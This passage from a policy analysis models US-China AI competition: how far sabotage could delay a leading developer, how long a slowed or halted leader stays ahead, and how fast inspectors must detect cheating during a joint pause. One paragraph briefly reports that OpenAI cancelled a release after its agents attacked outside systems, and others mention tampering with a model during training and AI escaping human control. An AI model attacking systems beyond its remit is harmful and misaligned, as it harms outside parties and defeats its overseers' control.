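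| Computing power destroyed | Delay at 13-fold yearly growth | Delay at 3.2-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 months | 14 months |
| Nine-tenths | 11 months | 24 months |

At the faster rate, China would have to destroy about 72 percent of a leading developer's computing power to cancel a six-month lead. The actual delay could be longer, because chipmakers can't replace so many chips at once and damaged buildings take time to repair. It could be shorter if the developer took over chips that were serving customers or borrowed them from other companies. If the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, as Parrack estimates, it could lose eight-ninths of it and still have as much as China.

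An attack on data centres also leaves the developer with its methods, its researchers and any weights stored elsewhere, so it could resume from its last model rather than start again. Stealing that model might be safer for a rival. Wildeford and Delaney think theft could keep China close enough that it would not need to attack. A defender of MAIM, commenting below their article, counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states, though China would still have fewer chips to run the model on.

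Sabotage might do more lasting harm by making a developer doubt its own models. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with an American model during training, or merely claim to have. The US armed forces might then hesitate to use the model, even if it worked perfectly.

### Whether the threat would bring restraint or war

A leading state might continue its AI project even if it believed the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues' argument that stopping voluntarily is about as bad for a state as being attacked, since it loses its AI programme either way. The argument omits the risk of a wider war, which the state avoids by stopping. But if sabotage can only delay a project, as MIRI expects in its essay, threatening it may not deter a government that thinks it is competing for control of the world. Its rivals would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets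 unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. That state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow it down. If rivals tied their threats to recursion in particular, the state might also choose less dangerous methods. This argument is more modest and more convincing than the claim that MAIM would deter states.

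The leader can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. If Chinese leaders decided that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, the threat would deter them from sabotage and the American AI project would go ahead.

Better computer security could make MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. States would lose the milder steps that give both sides time to back down.

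Rendall and colleagues also worry about miscalculation. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each side might enter a war expecting to win. One side might not even know that the other had already broken into its systems. Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches the other's research for signs of danger and is ready to attack even when those signs are ambiguous.

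Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They propose reducing the dangers through inspections, regular talks and agreed steps of escalation. They are right that states can sabotage each other without a doctrine. But this doesn't answer Mazarr's objection that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

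Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that each spread out and protect its data centres so that neither has to rely on the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making American AI more resilient. A well-protected leader has less reason to fear a surprise attack, but its rivals have fewer ways to stop it if it starts a reckless recursion. Mazarr can accept that because he expects no sudden leap, but it is a serious weakness if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion.

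Both sides of the dispute see some use in agreements. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that neither state would trust a voluntary halt unless it could detect and stop cheating, and they regard the threat of sabotage as one way to stop it.

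## How long a leading state could slow its AI development and stay ahead

No agreement obliges China to slow its AI development, so if the United States slowed down now, it would do so alone. Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how much the country could slow down. He thinks delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers used the time to work on safety. But the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind. If American companies could delay by no more than that, they would gain at most half of the one-year delay.

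A follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does, so the leader can halt for longer than its current lead before the follower catches up. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, forecasters estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

Amodei wants companies to slow down together rather than halt. Each would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators this access. Companies in democratic countries would also agree to limit the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Amodei calls in his second essay for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds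 the next AI, and that a 14-day version already applies inside Anthropic.

One company can achieve little by slowing down alone. In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), when one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but it provides for safety audits and doesn't limit the speed of development. A slowdown would therefore probably need a government rule that binds every American developer.

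### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan calculates the catch-up time by assuming that each month the follower gains *a* points of ability from its own research and closes a share δ of the remaining gap *G* by copying. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month.

To find when the follower catches up, add the constant *a*/δ to the gap. The monthly shrinkage *a* + δ*G* equals δ × (*G* + *a*/δ), so this sum shrinks at the constant rate δ. After *t* months it equals:

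(*G* + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*)

The follower draws level when the gap is zero and only *a*/δ remains. Setting the expression equal to *a*/δ and solving for *t* gives:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt gained *a* + δ*G* points a month, so its lag was *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months. The ratio of its gains from copying to its gains from its own research was *u* = δ*G*/*a*. The catch-up time divided by the lag is then (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, this ratio is 2 and *u* is about 3.9, which means copying made up about 80 percent of the follower's progress before the halt.

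The twelve months are an input to this calculation, not a result. They are the AI Futures Project's judgment, as is the range for the lead, and nobody has measured how long China would take to catch up with a halted leader. If the lead is four months, the same catch-up time implies that copying supplies 94 percent of Chinese progress. If it is eight months, the share is 58 percent. The formula also works in the other direction, giving the catch-up time for a six-month lag at different shares of copying:

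| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

Estimates of China's dependence on American AI provide a rough check. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could learn nothing from American ones. At its past pace, China would then need 13 to 14 months to reach the level at which the United States stopped. Its actual lag is six or seven months, which suggests that it would catch up in seven to 13 months. A year is therefore plausible but towards the high end.

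### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader keeps gaining ν points a month, the gap settles at (ν − *a*)/δ, where the leader and follower progress at the same rate. The follower overtakes only if ν is less than *a*, the rate at which it gains points from its own research.

Suppose both sides were gaining 2 points a month and the follower was 12 points behind. With the six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time, about 0.4 points of the follower's monthly gain would come from its own research. The next table shows what happens if the leader slows down and stays at the lower speed. The last column gives the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader later stopped altogether.

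| Leader's speed | Gap in the long run | When the follower overtakes | Catch-up time in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (2 points a month) | 12 points | Never | 12 months |
| Half | 4.5 points | Never | 6.8 months |
| A quarter | 0.7 points | Never | 1.6 months |
| A tenth | None | After 16 months | None |
| Halted | None | After 12 months | None |

A leading state could develop AI at half its former speed indefinitely and stay ahead, but it would lose almost half of its time to respond to a surprise. At a quarter of its former speed, it would have less than two months to respond.

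These figures assume constant speeds. In Gan's fuller model, computing power keeps growing and better AI speeds up research. The model covers the period from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Research speed rises only with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. The Chinese follower's own research is about 13 percent as fast as the leader's full-speed research at the same level of ability. The leader can therefore stay ahead while devoting less than 1 percent of its computing power to research, compared with 50 percent at full speed.

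That minimum is so low because Gan fitted the model to a follower that gets most of its progress by copying. Even so, American companies could go below it. Gan calculates that if they ignored China and chose one research share for their joint benefit, they would stretch the 18 months to 69, but the Chinese follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

### Which kind of slowdown

The AI Futures Project describes several rules the US government could impose. The government could order a temporary pause, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It could reserve 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5 percent for improving their models. It could bar companies from using models less than nine months old in AI research. The forecasters would eventually prefer a ceiling on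 risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

They like a risk ceiling because it slows companies most in the late stages, when they think extra time is most valuable. Gan's results suggest the opposite if China keeps racing, because late delays let the follower draw close just when AI is most dangerous, and Gan assumes that the follower takes less care over safety. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe in his model under two assumptions about how the danger ends.

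| American policy while China races | If the danger ends when either country finishes | If both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Twelve-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models in AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Gan fitted the model to a 75 percent risk for one country at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so these results shouldn't be read as forecasts. The comparison between the columns is more useful. A one-sided slowdown greatly reduces the risk only if the first country to finish can then protect everyone from the other's AI. If it can't, the United States would stay ahead but still face most of the danger.

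### Less computing power or later releases

In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined two kinds of American policy and concluded that the lead would probably survive both.

The first way is to limit inputs, such as the computing power that companies spend on research or their use of AI to do it. ChinaTalk expects this to use up part of the lead but not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half of its research computing power loses much less than half of its progress. In an example from Gan's companion paper, cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of computing power lengthens the 18 months to 22. At the growth rates used earlier for sabotage, losing half the computing power would cause a delay of three to seven months, and the whole measured lead is seven months.

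Parrack is also optimistic. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could then cut its research computing power by about 70 percent and still keep pace with the Chinese company's research. Alternatively, the United States could devote twice as much computing power to research as China does and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

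The other policy would let companies keep building models but make them wait longer before release so they could test them for safety. If copying speeds up Chinese developers by about six months and American companies delay their releases by six months more, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap between American and Chinese developers would probably hold and might widen.

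The public gap would look smaller, though, because people would compare new Chinese models with American ones that had been held back for an extra six months. Many would conclude that China was catching up. Delayed releases would also do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because a company could still use its unreleased model to build the next one. For that reason, ChinaTalk does not count this policy as pacing. A spy could also still steal the model.

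### What might make the lead disappear faster

Chinese companies may depend less on American ones than these calculations assume, though ChinaTalk doubts it because American companies can run many more experiments. The new defences against distillation will help test this. If Chinese companies stay six months behind even when they can copy much less, their own research must be stronger than Gan assumes, and the catch-up time must be shorter than a year. If they fall further behind, his assumption will look more plausible. The results will be hard to interpret, partly because Chinese developers could get round some of the defences with a method researchers have already used, which is to train models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

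AI that speeds up AI research is a more serious problem. Amodei thinks it has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. A Chinese company that reached the same stage could speed up in the same way, even if American companies had stopped. In Gan's model, the same computing power produces ten times as much progress at the end of the 18 months as at the beginning. AI that can do research also makes chips more valuable, because they can run AI researchers, and the United States has many more chips than China.

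The timing of a slowdown therefore matters. The AI Futures Project favors slowing companies sharply once AI can replace all their software engineers. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to slow down sharply before then. An early slowdown could use up the lead before the most dangerous stage. But American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. A company that slowed down and quickly improved its security might have a larger lead at the most dangerous stage.

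A slowdown could also cost American companies revenue and leave them less to spend on chips. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose revenue but doubts that their customers would necessarily switch to Chinese companies. Under the AI Futures Project's rules, companies could sell customers much of the computing power they no longer used for research. They would probably find buyers, since 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon has said it will not have enough to meet demand in 2026 or 2027. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users are already moving to cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that stopped improving its models would find it harder to justify higher prices.

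Parrack suggests that slowing down might not lose any time. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents attacked outside systems. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. The time saved would offset part of a mild slowdown, but it can't make up for a delay of a year or two.

### Whether any lead would be large enough

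Many people in Washington told Qian the United States should get further ahead before it slows down. Qian thinks they will never feel far enough ahead. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models to be months behind, yet people keep saying that China is about to win.

Some people fear China's progress in AI partly because they consider more than the quality of its models. They point to China's engineers, electricity and data, the popularity of its open-weight models, and its use of AI throughout the economy. Qian argues that they often mistake government ambitions for achievements and treat a few examples as typical. DeepSeek's success, for instance, makes Chinese talent look abundant, but at the end of 2025 the company had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Since there is always another Chinese advantage to fear, the argument for getting ahead before regulating the speed of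 AI development can be repeated indefinitely.

Some people who stress the importance of keeping the lead have supported policies that could shrink it. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks, who said every month counted, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

Gan's model can help a government judge whether its lead is large enough. The government can decide how many months its safety work needs and check whether the follower's catch-up time is longer, with some margin for error. In the model, the usual measures for widening the lead add little. Halving the rate at which China copies would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing China's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, would lengthen it to 13.5. Both are well short of the two years at the upper end of Amodei's hopes. If Washington waited a year for such measures to take effect, it would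 gain at most a few extra months, and AI models would be a year more powerful by then.

People who distrust the estimates can reasonably ask for a wider margin. But as Qian complains, no evidence about Chinese models could satisfy them unless they say how wide it should be.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to police

If both countries paused, neither would lose ground, so the American lead would no longer limit how long they could pause. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause reduces the risk hardly more than an American pause of the same length, so the advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer.

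But the longer a slowdown lasts, the faster a follower that cheats could catch up. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips to serve their customers, so their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after one year has the same models as at the start, but its own research is twice as fast, or four times as fast after two years. Copying doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by less than half each year, from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

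Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on. Gan assigns values to winning, losing and cooperating, and finds that cheating stops being worthwhile if inspectors have about a 32 percent chance of discovering it before the follower catches up. That would deter a government that weighed its chances as Gan does, but a government that cheated anyway would have about a two in three chance of succeeding. Its rival might want that chance to be no more than one in ten. The table shows how quickly, on average, inspectors would have to discover cheating to meet each standard.

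| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time | Average time to discovery that makes cheating unattractive | Average time to discovery that leaves a cheat a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 5.2 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 3.7 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 3.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 2.5 months |

The table also assumes the leader could restart immediately. If it needed a month to decide and get its researchers back to work, inspectors would have a month less.

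Faster inspection costs more, and in Gan's example the two countries no longer find it worth the cost after about 19 months. They could continue for almost 32 months if inspection cost half as much, but would never start if it cost twice as much. An agreement that also made China match American safety research would last about 25 months, because cooperation would then be safer and worth more to both sides. Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so the direction of these changes matters more than the exact number of months.

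China would also have to worry about American cheating. In Gan's main example, China always has 12 months to respond. If that time also shrinks as American computing power grows, the agreement could end after about a year.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a much longer agreement. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040.

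Under the plan, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Companies may train models only in audited data centres. The plan also involves modifying chips so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Companies publish their research, which makes cheating easier to notice and removes much of the reward for a secret discovery. Publication would also give Chinese companies American methods that they now have to copy or steal, so the forecasters would not recommend it if the United States slowed down alone.

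A five-year pause is far longer than any in Gan's example. Extending his calculation to the end of the fifth year gives a catch-up time of only about one month. This figure is a rough guide at best, because Gan's pause begins at an earlier stage of AI than Plan A's. The modified chips could also delay a cheat, who would have to convert them before using them for training. If the agreement also limited the number of new chips, the catch-up time would stop shrinking, but customers would go without the extra computing power.

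The forecasters warn that chips accumulated during a pause could make AI advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed. To address this, they propose "mutually assured compute destruction", which would make a form of sabotage part of the agreement instead of an alternative to it. They also want governments to prevent the growth of "dark compute", meaning chips that inspectors don't know about. The number of smuggled chips in China is already uncertain, so the first declaration could be hard to check.

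### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed it in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticized Amodei's first essay, which called for strict chip controls. The state newspaper China Daily described the proposal as an attempt to "blunt China's AI advance".

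The same China Daily article said the two countries should cooperate on dangers neither could manage alone, and it welcomed a planned dialogue on AI safety. Chinese regulators have also warned that AI may escape human control, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing may therefore be more willing to discuss safety than its reaction to Amodei suggests, as long as the talks do not start from the premise that the United States must keep its lead.

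On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before a summit between the two leaders, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS had warned that it would probably disappoint AI company heads who wanted coordinated pacing of AI development. They argued that agreements on AI needed verification rather than trust.

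Gan in November and ChinaTalk in December still described a pacing agreement as a possibility. An incident channel could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not let either government count the other's chips or find out what the other was training.
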